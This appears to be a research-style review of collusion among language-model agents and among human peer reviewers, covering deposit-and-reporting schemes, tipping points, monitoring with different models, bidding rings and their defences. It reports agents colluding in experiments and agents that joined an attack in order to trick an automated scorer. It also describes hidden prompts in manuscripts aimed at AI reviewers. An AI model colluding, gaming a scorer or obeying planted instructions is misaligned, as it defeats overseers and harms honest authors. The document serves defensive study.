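The required deposit is largest for a pair of colluders, at Mu/2, or half the total profit from all tasks in the system. For ten colluders, it falls to about 1% of the total profit. The calculation omits any savings from shirking, which would raise the required deposit.

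| Coalition size | Reporter's reward | Smallest deposit, as a share of all profit | Chance of acceptance above which a false report pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 deposit | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 deposits | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9 deposits | 1.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 99 deposits | 0.01% | 1% |

Large coalitions are thus more fragile than small ones, the reverse of what happens when an overseer has to search for colluders without help. A coalition could make its members post a bond that they lose if they report, but the bond would have to exceed (n-1)D to cancel the reward, so it grows with the coalition too. Liu and colleagues also keep the reporter anonymous so that the others don't know whom to punish, but in a coalition of two, the other agent knows who reported. The scheme is therefore weakest against pairs, the only groups that Shi and colleagues tested.

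Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents, with two to five colluders among them. Some pairs of colluders blocked other agents' access to tasks, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to 62.3%. A valid report of the collusion returned that share to its baseline. The experimenters included one whistleblower in those runs, so the result doesn't show that agents will report collusion on their own.

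In a separate test, which is more informative about language models' choices, all the models colluded when there was no deposit. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding with a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2,000. These deposits are much smaller than the formula's worst-case deposit, which would be about 50,000 for 1,000 tasks paying 100 each if the work cost nothing. The models may have expected smaller gains from colluding, or they may have taken the reporting rule as a sign that they should behave.

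#### False reports

A reward for accusing others also tempts agents to accuse the innocent. Liu and colleagues require the reporter to put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the manager rejects the report. If the manager wrongly accepts a false report with probability p, the liar's expected gain is

p(n-1)D - (1-p)D.

This is positive when p is greater than 1/n. A false report against a supposed coalition of two pays only if the manager believes it more than half the time, but against a supposed coalition of a hundred, any chance above 1% is enough. The feature that makes large coalitions fragile therefore also makes it attractive to falsely accuse large groups. Raising the deposit doesn't help, because D multiplies both the reward and the loss.

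In the simulation, false reporters earned about 6,000 and honest agents about 7,000, a difference of one deposit. But the manager rejected every false report, in effect setting p to zero. Liu and colleagues argue that p would be small because the manager waits to see whether the accused agents behave as the report predicts. That test should work when a robot blocks a doorway, but less well for checkers, because two honest agents that approve each other's good work look much like two colluders. A designer could cap the reward or demand stronger evidence for larger accusations.

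#### Agents with one owner

The scheme assumes that each agent is an independent party. If one owner runs all n members of a coalition, the deposits paid to the reporter only move between that owner's accounts, so the owner has no financial reason to report.

The reward also shrinks when an owner runs several but not all of the coalition's agents. An owner with m of the n agents gains (n-1)D through the reporter but loses (m-1)D through its other agents, for a net gain of (n-m)D. In a coalition of five, an owner with four agents gains one deposit, while an owner with one agent gains four. The net reward is one deposit for each agent that belongs to another owner, so adding sybils does not increase it.

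A shared owner matters less if each agent tries to maximise its own balance. Two agents in one company's system might still report each other to earn points, just as Shi and colleagues' agents broke a rule to earn them. But a company that trains its agents to maximise their combined earnings would remove that motive. For independent owners, a designer could restore some of the deterrent by destroying half of the confiscated deposits. A single owner would then lose money when one of its agents reported the others, but an honest reporter would earn only half as much unless the designer doubled everyone's deposit.

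## Group size and tipping points among copies of one model

Two checkers can start approving each other's work as soon as both are willing. Other schemes, like the Johns Hopkins exam boycott, need a minimum number of participants. An agent loses out if it joins such a scheme and too few others do, so its decision depends on how many it expects to join. A small change in those expectations can tip a group from almost no collusion to almost complete collusion.

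Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each of three rounds, all the agents decided at the same time whether to collude. Collusion succeeded if at least t agents chose it, with t set at 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the paper's main example, success raised every agent's capital by 20%, including agents that had not colluded. If collusion failed, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The agents saw everyone's choices and the result before the next round.

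The researchers also trained two versions of the model to avoid colluding, one with DPO and one with GRPO. DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair, here the refusal to collude. GRPO has the model produce several answers and rewards some more than others, here the refusals. Both methods reduced the initial rate of collusion. With t at 4, it was 77% for the original model, 57% for the DPO version and 36% for the GRPO version.

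Collusion in later rounds depended mainly on t, the number of colluders the scheme needed to succeed. When t was two or four, early successes led more agents to join, and collusion rose from round to round even in the trained versions. In one game with the GRPO version and a t of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When t was six or eight, early failures led fewer agents to join, and collusion often fell to almost nothing by the third round.

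After a successful first round, agents usually colluded more than 75% of the time in the second, and often more than 90%. The GRPO version with a t of 4 colluded 100% of the time, but that figure may come from very few games. The initial rates of 77%, 57% and 36% match 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56, the number of choices eight agents would make in seven games. If the GRPO agents chose independently at their initial rate, only about two games in seven would have succeeded in the first round.

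Differences between scenarios may also explain the link between success in the first round and collusion in the second. Han and colleagues wrote seven scenarios, and one that made colluding sound attractive would raise the rate of collusion in both rounds. They could test whether first-round success itself leads to later collusion by showing agents an invented first-round result, much as Fish and colleagues replaced their pricing agents' notes.

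"Collusion" is also a strong word for some of this behaviour. In the paper's sample prompt, each agent decides whether to invest $1 million in a shared pool, and if enough agents invest, everybody gains and nobody loses. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experience can override a trained preference than that these agents would cooperate to harm someone.

### When joining pays

Han and colleagues describe the temptation to collude with an incentive ratio:

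k = (high reward - medium reward) / (medium reward - low reward).

The high reward is for success, the low one for colluders who fail, and the medium one for agents that stay out of a failed attempt. If success multiplies an agent's capital by 1.8 and failure by 0.8, the agent can gain 80% of its capital or lose 20%, so k is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.2, k is 0.25. The researchers tested five values from 0.25 to 4.

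Suppose first that agents who stay out always receive the medium reward. If P is the chance that enough others join, joining pays when P times the possible gain is greater than (1-P) times the possible loss. Dividing by the loss gives kP > 1-P, or

P > 1/(1+k).

An agent therefore needs a 20% chance of success when k is 4, a 50% chance when k is 1 and an 80% chance when k is 0.25. Increasing k sixteenfold lowers the required chance from 80% to 20%, while changing t can move the actual chance from almost certain to very unlikely.

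This rule needs a correction for Han and colleagues' game, where agents that stay out share in a success. Joining changes an agent's own reward in only two cases. If exactly t-1 others join, the agent turns a failure into a success. If fewer than t-1 join, it loses money with them. If t or more others join, it receives the high reward either way. Joining therefore pays when

k × P(exactly t-1 others join) > P(fewer than t-1 others join).

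In the table, each of the seven other agents is assumed to have an independent 77% chance of joining, which is the original model's initial rate when t is 4.

| | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that enough others join | over 99.9% | 99% | 79% | 16% |
| k above which joining pays, if those who stay out get nothing extra | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 5.3 |
| k above which joining pays, if those who stay out share the gain | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 5.3 |

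Under the game's actual rules, an agent benefits from joining at every tested value of the incentive ratio k when t is 2 or 4, and at none when t is 8. Whether joining is beneficial depends on k only when t is 6. This fits the results, in which k played a secondary role and mattered most in borderline cases. When t was 6, collusion by the original model rose over the three rounds only when k was 4.

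The table suggests that a k of 1 or 2 should also have been enough at that threshold, but agents may have expected fewer others to join a harder scheme. If each agent thought any other agent had between about a 52% and 61% chance of joining, joining would be worthwhile at a k of 4 but not at a k of 2.

But the agents probably weren't making this calculation. In the game where five of eight colluded and only four were needed, the three that stayed out earned the same 20% as the rest. If they expected the same five to collude again, they had nothing to gain by joining, yet two of the three joined in the next round and the last one followed. Han and colleagues attribute this to imitation. They report that two of the agents referred to the earlier result when they changed their minds.

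### A fixed number and a fixed share

Han and colleagues always used eight agents, so their experiment doesn't show what happens as a group grows, but the formulas give a prediction. If agents are more reluctant, each might join with an independent probability of 30%. In a group of eight with a t of 6, an agent that joins needs at least five of the other seven to join too, which happens about 3% of the time. In a group of 16 with the same t, it needs at least five of the other 15, which happens about 48% of the time.

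| | 6 of 8 | 6 of 16 | 6 of 32 | 12 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that enough others join | 3% | 48% | 98% | 0.07% |
| k above which joining pays, if those who stay out get nothing extra | 34 | 1.1 | 0.02 | about 1,500 |
| k above which joining pays, if those who stay out share the gain | 39 | 2.5 | 0.6 | about 1,700 |

A threshold set as a fixed number thus offers less protection as the group grows. A website that removes a post after six complaints is much easier to abuse when it has thousands of users than when it has eight. A threshold set as a share of the group does not weaken in this way. Reaching 12 of 16 is about forty times less likely than reaching six of eight, although the share is the same, because the proportion of agents that join tends to stay closer to 30% in a larger group.

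Sharing the gain slows the growth of collusion somewhat, because an agent in a large group can leave the risk to others. With 32 agents, t = 6 and k = 1, where an agent can gain or lose 20% of its capital, joining raises an agent's expected capital by only about 0.3%, because the scheme would very probably succeed without that agent.

A scheme's need for a fixed share of agents protects the designer only while agents are reluctant to join. If each agent had a 90% chance of joining, a scheme needing six of eight would succeed 97% of the time, and one needing 12 of 16 would succeed 99% of the time. In Han and colleagues' experiment, willingness often exceeded 90% after a single success. A high threshold may therefore prevent a first success but would do little to stop a group that has already had one.

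The calculation also assumes that agents decide independently, and copies of one model may not. If 16 copies behaved identically, with a 30% chance of all joining, they would reach any threshold 30% of the time. That is hundreds of times more likely than with independent agents if a scheme needs 12 of them, but less likely if it needs six.

### How larger groups settle on a word

Groups can tip even when the rules contain no threshold. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave both agents 100 points if their words matched and took 50 from each if they didn't. Each agent then saw its partner's word and could remember its last five encounters. Neither word earned more points than the other, and the prompt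 left out the group's size and how the game selected partners.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, most of which had a social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Every agent in a group ran on the same model. Querying a model for thousands of agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated groups of up to about 10,000 agents that chose words with those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with experiments that queried the models directly.

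In this experiment, an individual bias is an agent's preference before it has interacted with any other agent. A collective bias is the whole group's tendency to settle on one word more often than the other. Flint and colleagues found three ways the two biases could differ, using 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each pair of words.

| Words | Agents on their own | Groups of 24 | Effect of interaction |
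|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | leaned towards "Mexican" | settled on "Mexican" more often than individuals chose it | amplified a bias |
| White, African | no clear preference | usually settled on "African" | created a bias |
| straight, gay | leaned towards "straight" | usually settled on "gay" | reversed a bias |

Both Llama and GPT-4o showed all three effects for these words, but the models often differed. For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same preferences across models. In groups, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama agents tended to settle on "his". Llama groups were the most predictable, settling on the same word in almost every run, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective biases at this size.

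Those mild biases grew stronger in larger groups. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. The outcome became certain with just two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but only with about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of at least six, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

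Chance explains much of the difference between small and large groups. In a small group, a few early matches can fill most agents' memories with the same word, and the others then follow. In a large group, early chance matches average out, and the result depends on how agents respond to a mixture of both words. An agent with no memory may choose evenly between the words but favour "African" once it has seen each equally often. Its partners remember that choice and become more likely to repeat it, so a slight preference spreads until everyone uses the same word.

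Large Llama groups often failed to agree when they had to choose between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Flint and colleagues kept the game simple by letting any agent meet any other and never mixing models. They also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Collective bias again grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

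### Agreement without a reason to collude

Flint and colleagues' agents earned points for matching their partners, as instructed, and gained nothing extra when the whole group adopted a particular word, so they were not colluding. A shared bias may still be harmful, for instance if the agents are choosing job applicants.

Agents can also come to agree without being rewarded for it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it all the other agents' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree, but most models tended to choose the more popular option.

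In that experiment, larger groups found it harder to agree. Agreement became exponentially unlikely above a certain group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the most that De Marzo and colleagues tried. These findings are compatible with the naming-game results because agents in the naming game met one partner at a time, remembered past meetings and earned points for matching. Together, the experiments suggest that the effect of adding agents depends on both the model and what agents can see of the group.

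The naming game does suggest a problem for rewarded groups. Suppose a designer rewards checkers whenever their verdicts match. They can earn the full reward by approving everything or rejecting everything, and the rule favours neither. If they behaved like the GPT-4o agents above, three checkers in a trial would approve everything in 60% of runs and reject everything in the rest, while a thousand in deployment would approve everything every time. The designer would see mixed results in the trial and complete failure in deployment without changing the rule or the model.

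A reward for the harmful outcome would add to this tendency, and a reward for the harmless one might not overcome it if the group had settled. But nobody has shown this for collusion. Flint and colleagues say only that researchers can no longer assume group size has a negligible effect on collusion.

After a group of agents has settled on a word, a minority that keeps using a different one, whatever their partners choose, can sometimes get the whole group to switch. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of agents needed. The required share changed with group size at first, then levelled off. In a simulation of large groups running a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

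Because the share levels off, the minority needed to tip a group grows in proportion to the group. At a threshold of 3%, it takes 30 agents in a group of a thousand and 300 in a group of ten thousand. Large groups are therefore harder to move for anyone who has to persuade independent agents one by one, but this is less of an obstacle for an owner who can easily add sybils. A designer might also be unable to correct a group with a few reliable agents, since a convention that a small minority established might take a majority to remove.

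Rewards can also lead large groups to the same bad outcome even when the agents aren't trying to agree. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where an agent can benefit from other agents' restraint or contributions without showing restraint or contributing itself. The researchers simulated cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread. Strategies written with a collective attitude made up 18% to 56% of the final population in groups of four, depending on the game, but only 9% to 19% in groups of 64. Selfish strategies dominated the larger groups and left everyone worse off.

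That result is consistent with the dilution of shared rewards in large groups. It is a failure to cooperate, so it isn't evidence that larger groups collude more. But it shows that selection alone can lead a large group to converge on behaviour the designer doesn't want.

### Copies that make the same choice at once

The agents in these experiments became alike by responding to each other or by copying successful strategies. Copies of one model can also make the same choice before they have interacted. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When asked to make something impressive, over half of another group built either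 a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could have discussed their plans and divided up the work, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared humans with language models in games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing the same action and sometimes for choosing different ones. Without either incentive, the models' choices were much more alike than the humans'. The models did far better than the humans when they had to match and far worse when they had to differ. A rule that depends on agents making different choices, such as one that sends them to look for different errors, may therefore work better with people than with copies of one model.

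One of Anthropic's experiments shows what can happen when copies fail to spread out. The agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

The agents were competing for places and got in each other's way, so this was congestion rather than collusion. The incentive to send extra requests grows with group size. Suppose a system picks requests at random and every agent sends one. In a pair, an agent that sends a second request raises its share of the places from 50% to 67%, an increase of a third. In a group of a hundred, a second request raises its share from 1% to nearly 2%, almost doubling it. If every agent does this, no agent's share improves and the system has twice as many requests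 to handle.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents all adopted the same strategy, then defected at the same time, and their total reward collapsed. A varied group might have lost only some of its reward, with a few agents defecting and the rest still cooperating.

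Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on good practice might prevent failures like the flooded queue. Whether it helped would depend on the agents' goals, because they could also use the forum to collude, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing test did with their private channel. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and instructions and will not all run on Claude.

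In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that these agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (summarised by Greenblatt, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

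Anderson distinguishes two ways this kind of mass misconduct can arise. Agents may persuade or imitate one another, or something in their shared surroundings may prompt each of them separately. The two are hard to tell apart, because an agent that finds others cheating may already have been looking for a way to cheat. The difference matters for prevention, because cutting off messages between agents would interrupt the first process but not the second. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to contain at present, though he suspects this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

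He also recommends monitoring a group with a different model from those in it, preferably one from another family, so that the same situation is less likely to mislead both the monitor and the group. The benefit may be limited, because models from different families still share many errors, as Kohli's judges did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is also true of more accurate models, so a mixture of leading models may be less varied than it looks.

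## Reviewers who trade favours in academic peer review

Participants in large computing conferences also check one another's work, but these agents are people. Researchers submit papers to be scored by other researchers, many of whom have submitted papers to the same conference. Reviewing is almost always unpaid, while an accepted paper can advance a career. An author who also reviews is a curator, so she can offer other authors a good score in exchange for a good score on her own paper.

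In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that AAAI, a major AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members. Nobody can match that many papers with reviewers by hand, so the organisers use a program.

The program starts with a text score from 0 to 1 for how closely a paper resembles a reviewer's own publications. Reviewers also bid on papers with labels such as "eager" or "not willing". *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers raised the text score to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for an eager bid, 1 for no bid and 20 for a refusal. A text score of 0.5 therefore became 0.84 with an eager bid and almost zero with a refusal. The standard method then picks the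 assignments with the highest total score, within limits on each reviewer's workload.

Letting reviewers bid for papers helps because text scores are crude and people write better reviews of papers they asked for. But reviewers can bid freely, and the organisers can't check whether their interest is genuine. Two reviewers can tell each other which papers they wrote, bid eagerly for each other's, and give them high scores. Partners in a large pool of reviewers would normally be unlikely to get each other's papers, but bidding makes it much more likely. In a simulation in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026), a reviewer had a 0.3% chance of receiving a partner's paper without bidding for it and a 31% chance with a bid.

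### Partners recruited in public

In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described rings of colluding reviewers, whose members usually knew each other already. Xing and Brian document a newer practice in which reviewers advertise for partners in WhatsApp groups, Telegram channels and posts on X, and strangers reply. Conferences check for conflicts of interest by looking for shared employers and joint publications, so they don't stop people who have only just met from reviewing each other's papers.

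In the summer of 2026, AAAI (2026) wrote to its members that it had received evidence of attempts to coordinate bids outside the conference's system. For the main rounds of assignment, it banned two authors from reviewing each other's papers, an arrangement called a 2-cycle, if each had bid for the other's paper. The organisers also made the assignment program avoid other 2-cycles, which can arise innocently in narrow fields, and promised to audit the reviews in any that remained. Penalties ranged from rejecting papers without review to banning people for several years. The letter is good evidence that people tried to make pacts, but it doesn't establish how many succeeded.

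Another case began in November 2025, when a flaw in OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for reviewing, exposed the names of authors and reviewers. People copied and shared online the details of over 10,000 papers, 45% of the submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. This made it easier for authors to find their previously anonymous reviewers. The organisers then received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and ICLR later wrote that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers of ACL and EACL, two conferences on language technology, warned that anyone who used the leaked names could face suspension, rejection or a ban of several years.

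### Why a stranger would keep the deal

Xing and Brian ask why two strangers would trust each other. Let b be the value to an author of one inflated review. Writing such a review takes extra effort, e, because it has to convince the paper's other reviewers. It is detected with probability d, in which case the reviewer receives a penalty S. A reviewer who inflates her partner's score takes on this effort and risk, but the score on her own paper depends on what he writes. Whatever he does, she is better off by e + dS if she reviews honestly.

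This holds no matter how valuable a publication is. If the two reviewers will never deal with each other again, each should expect the other to review honestly, so neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper or advertise for a partner.

Repeated deadlines change the calculation. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, authors can always read their own reviews, and a recruitment group can remember who failed to deliver. The partners are then in a position much like that of the sellers in the repeated pricing game. If a is the chance that a bid leads to an assignment and c is the cost of using up a bid on a partner's paper, each round brings an expected gain of ab and costs a(e + dS) + c. A cheat avoids the cost once and loses all later favours. Colluding therefore pays if the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the gain:

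δ ≥ (e + dS)/b + c/(ab).

Xing and Brian set δ at 0.85, S at 5b and c at 0.02b. If a handwritten review takes effort worth 0.40b, bids succeed 31% of the time and the chance of detection is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.71, so the deal holds. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, the total is 0.96 and the deal fails.

They then simulated 20,000 agents who differed in patience and in how much they valued a good review. Each agent decided whether colluding would benefit it, given how many others were colluding, and the simulation ran until the number of colluders stopped changing. In the table, "machine help" means that a language model helps write the review, and "author's draft" means that the paper's author writes it and the reviewer submits it with light changes. The last row applies the formula to a typical pair whose bids succeed 31% of the time.

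| | Handwritten | Machine help | Author's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, as a share of b | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Agents able to sustain collusion | 68.2% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| The same, if all value a review equally | 87.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| The same, if values vary twice as much | 51.9% | 75.1% | 80.8% |
| Chance of detection at which a typical pair stops | 7.7% | 14% | 16% |

Reducing the effort of reviewing made collusion easier at every level of variation in the table, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The percentages count agents who would profit from colluding if they had no scruples, not the share of real reviewers likely to collude. The table also suggests that banning language models would have a limited effect, since partners can reduce the reviewer's effort to almost nothing by drafting each other's reviews by hand.

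### What happens as more reviewers collude

The formula treats each pair separately, but colluders affect one another. As their number grows, more of them compete for the same assignments, so each bid is less likely to succeed. A larger network of suspicious bids is also easier to detect. The formula predicts that collusion will last until the chance of detection reaches 0.113. In the simulation it collapsed at 0.079 because both effects had already made it less profitable.

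Both thresholds depend on the assumed penalty. If the penalty for being caught were 10b instead of 5b, the formula's threshold would halve to about 0.057. A multi-year ban could easily be that severe for a researcher. So 0.079 is useful for comparing the simulation with the formula, but conferences shouldn't treat it as a target for their detectors.

Competition and easier detection also discourage people from trusting a new partner. Whoever reveals a paper first risks being reported, which Xing and Brian assume would mean a loss of 3b. By their formula, the risk is worth taking if at least 57% of the people who reply are genuine colluders. In the simulation the threshold was 63%, because both forces made each partnership less valuable.

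Variety among the agents reduced collusion when the chance of detection was low, but let it persist at higher chances. When all 20,000 agents were identical, they all colluded at low chances of detection, and collusion collapsed at 0.060, compared with 0.079 in the varied population. Some agents in the varied population never found collusion worthwhile, but those who gained most from it kept colluding after others stopped. With fewer colluders left, they faced less competition and were harder to find.

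Xing and Brian linked both forces to the fraction of agents who colluded and didn't vary the population size. In their model, a conference that doubled in size would therefore gain no extra protection if that fraction stayed the same. Growth could even help colluders if it made partners easier to find. At the model's default payoffs, advertising for a partner is worthwhile with only five readers, each with a 1% chance of replying.

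*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) partially tests how much colluders compete. The researchers simulated a small conference with 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers played by a DeepSeek model, and told some reviewers to collude in groups of two or three. About 18 colluders obtained 64% of their intended assignments, and about 47 obtained 62%. The groups therefore competed little, probably because each wanted its own members' papers.

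#### Why rings of four gained most

In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, colluding in a pair raised an author's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points, from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 points in rings of four and fell in larger rings. Each paper receives three reviews, so an author's three partners in a ring of four can fill every reviewer place, and a fourth partner would add nothing.

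The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers tested only rings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 members. Fear of detection can't explain the peak, since the simulation accepted the best-scoring quarter of papers and penalised nobody.

A separate formula that does include detection puts the best number of partners at 4.6 for handwritten reviews and 8.6 for reviews that take no effort. These figures imply that each extra partner raises the chance of detection by about one percentage point per review. But a reviewer in the simulation could take only five papers, so the best whole number of partners rises only from four to five. The formula also ignores the limit of three reviews per paper, which is why it gives larger rings than the simulation does.

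### Who loses a place

Xing and Brian's simulated conference had 9,000 reviewers and accepted about 1,500 of 6,000 papers. When 5% of the reviewers colluded in the most elaborate way, 70 honest papers lost their places, and when 10% did, 129 lost theirs. In the 5% case, the papers that lost places were about as good as those that replaced them, so the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, and an organiser who looked only at that average would miss the problem.

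Colluders took fewer places from honest authors than the number of displaced papers suggests. When 5% of reviewers colluded in pairs and hid their bids among ordinary ones, 51 honest papers lost their places. If those 450 reviewers had one paper each, a rise of 3.2 percentage points in their acceptance rate gave them only about 14 extra acceptances. The other 37 or so places must have gone to different honest papers, because the collusive bids also changed who reviewed everyone else's papers.

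*CABAL* found a similar pattern. On a scale of 1 to 10, colluding reviewers scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did, which raised those papers' average score by almost 0.9 points. But about 23 of the 30 papers that an independent grader ranked highest stayed in the top 30, with or without collusion. Zhou and colleagues instructed the agents to favour their partners, so the experiment measures the damage from collusion, not how readily language models would choose to collude.

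### Text aimed at AI reviewers

An author can manipulate a review without a partner if a language model writes it. In July 2025, researchers found 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another said the text was a test to catch reviewers who misused AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. It also warns that the true number was probably higher, since a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently.

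Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording an abstract, without adding hidden text or changing the science, raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88.

This kind of curator manipulation is easier to scale up than a bidding ring. A colluder must find a partner for each inflated review and usually owes a favour in return, but one reworded abstract can influence every AI review of the paper. Using several models may offer only limited protection, since Gal's method worked without knowledge of which model would write the review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at one conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated. If these were spread at random, about half of all papers with three reviews would have at least one.

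Some conferences have responded by setting traps for reviewers who break rules against using AI. The organisers of ICML 2026 hid text in the papers they sent out that made language models include telltale phrases in their reviews. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use such models, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. ICML stressed that it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The trap discourages the AI use that makes an author's hidden instructions effective, though it doesn't remove those instructions.

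NeurIPS, another AI conference, used the same method in 2026 and caused some confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers. A trap is easy to add to thousands of papers, but it works less well once reviewers know to look for it.

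AAAI instead ran an official AI review alongside the human ones. *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes a step that processed every paper's file before the AI review, as well as automated and semi-automated checks for violations. An official system lets organisers control what the model reads, but it also gives every author the same model to target, and careful rewording to sway that model can look like ordinary editing.

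### What each defence costs

Organisers can make bidding rings less effective by randomising assignments, limiting mutual review or looking for the rings. Xing and Brian tested the first two against an elaborate ring. Each member bid for one other member's paper, hid that bid among ordinary ones, and inflated their text scores. The table gives the results and adds ring detection for comparison. "Match quality" is the average text score of honest reviewers' assignments, compared with the best the program could achieve.

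| Defence | Match quality | Ring's bids that succeed | As submissions grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.3% | – |
| Limit on mutual review | 100% | 66.5% | Stays cheap, but rings of three still avoid it |
| Random assignment | 96.8% | 31.1% | The cap on each match still applies |
| Both | 96.8% | 30.8% | Same as random assignment |
| Ring detection | No direct cost, unless organisers exclude honest reviewers | 67.3% until organisers act | More honest reviewers to investigate |

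#### Limits on mutual review

Limiting 2-cycles, in which two reviewers are assigned each other's papers, barely lowers match quality because few honest assignments form them. When Cui and colleagues removed the penalty for 2-cycles in a test of AAAI's program, match quality rose by only 0.1%, while the number of 2-cycles went from 0 to 197.

The limit doesn't stop much collusion. Against simple pairs, it reduced the share of successful bids only from 31% to 26%. If each bid has a 31% chance of success, both partners receive each other's papers only about 10% of the time. The rest of the time, the limit has nothing to block, and one partner can still do the other a favour and have it returned at a later conference.

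Three reviewers can also get around the limit, since A can review B, B can review C and C can review A. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that also avoid these longer cycles. But more honest reviewers are in cycles when longer ones are counted. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 7% of honest reviewers belonged to a cycle of two in the bids, and 18% to a cycle of up to four.

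#### Random assignment

Random assignment caps the chance that any particular reviewer receives any particular paper. Xing and Brian set this cap at 35%, so even the best-disguised bid would usually fail. A lower cap would give more protection but worse matches. Xing and Brian cite earlier work in which randomisation reduced match quality by 5–15%.

AAAI's experience suggests that a large conference can guard against collusion with little loss of match quality. For 2026 it combined random assignment with penalties for 2-cycles and for assigning past co-authors to the same paper, and favoured reviewers from different regions. Cui and colleagues report that the first round, with 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality. The number of 2-cycles based on bids fell from 950 under the old method to zero, though many of those may have been innocent. Each round's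 assignment took less than 30 minutes. Their measure of match quality includes bids, so separating two colluders counts as a loss even if it improves the reviews.

If a larger conference attracts enough reviewers, assigning them at random should lose less expertise, because each paper will have more suitable reviewers. A narrow field may not benefit, since it can have few experts however large the conference becomes.

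Colluders can partly compensate for randomised assignment by recruiting more partners. If each partner independently has a 31% chance of receiving an author's paper, three partners give her a 67% chance of at least one friendly review, the same chance one partner gave her before randomisation. However, she would owe more favours in return, and the larger group would be easier to detect.

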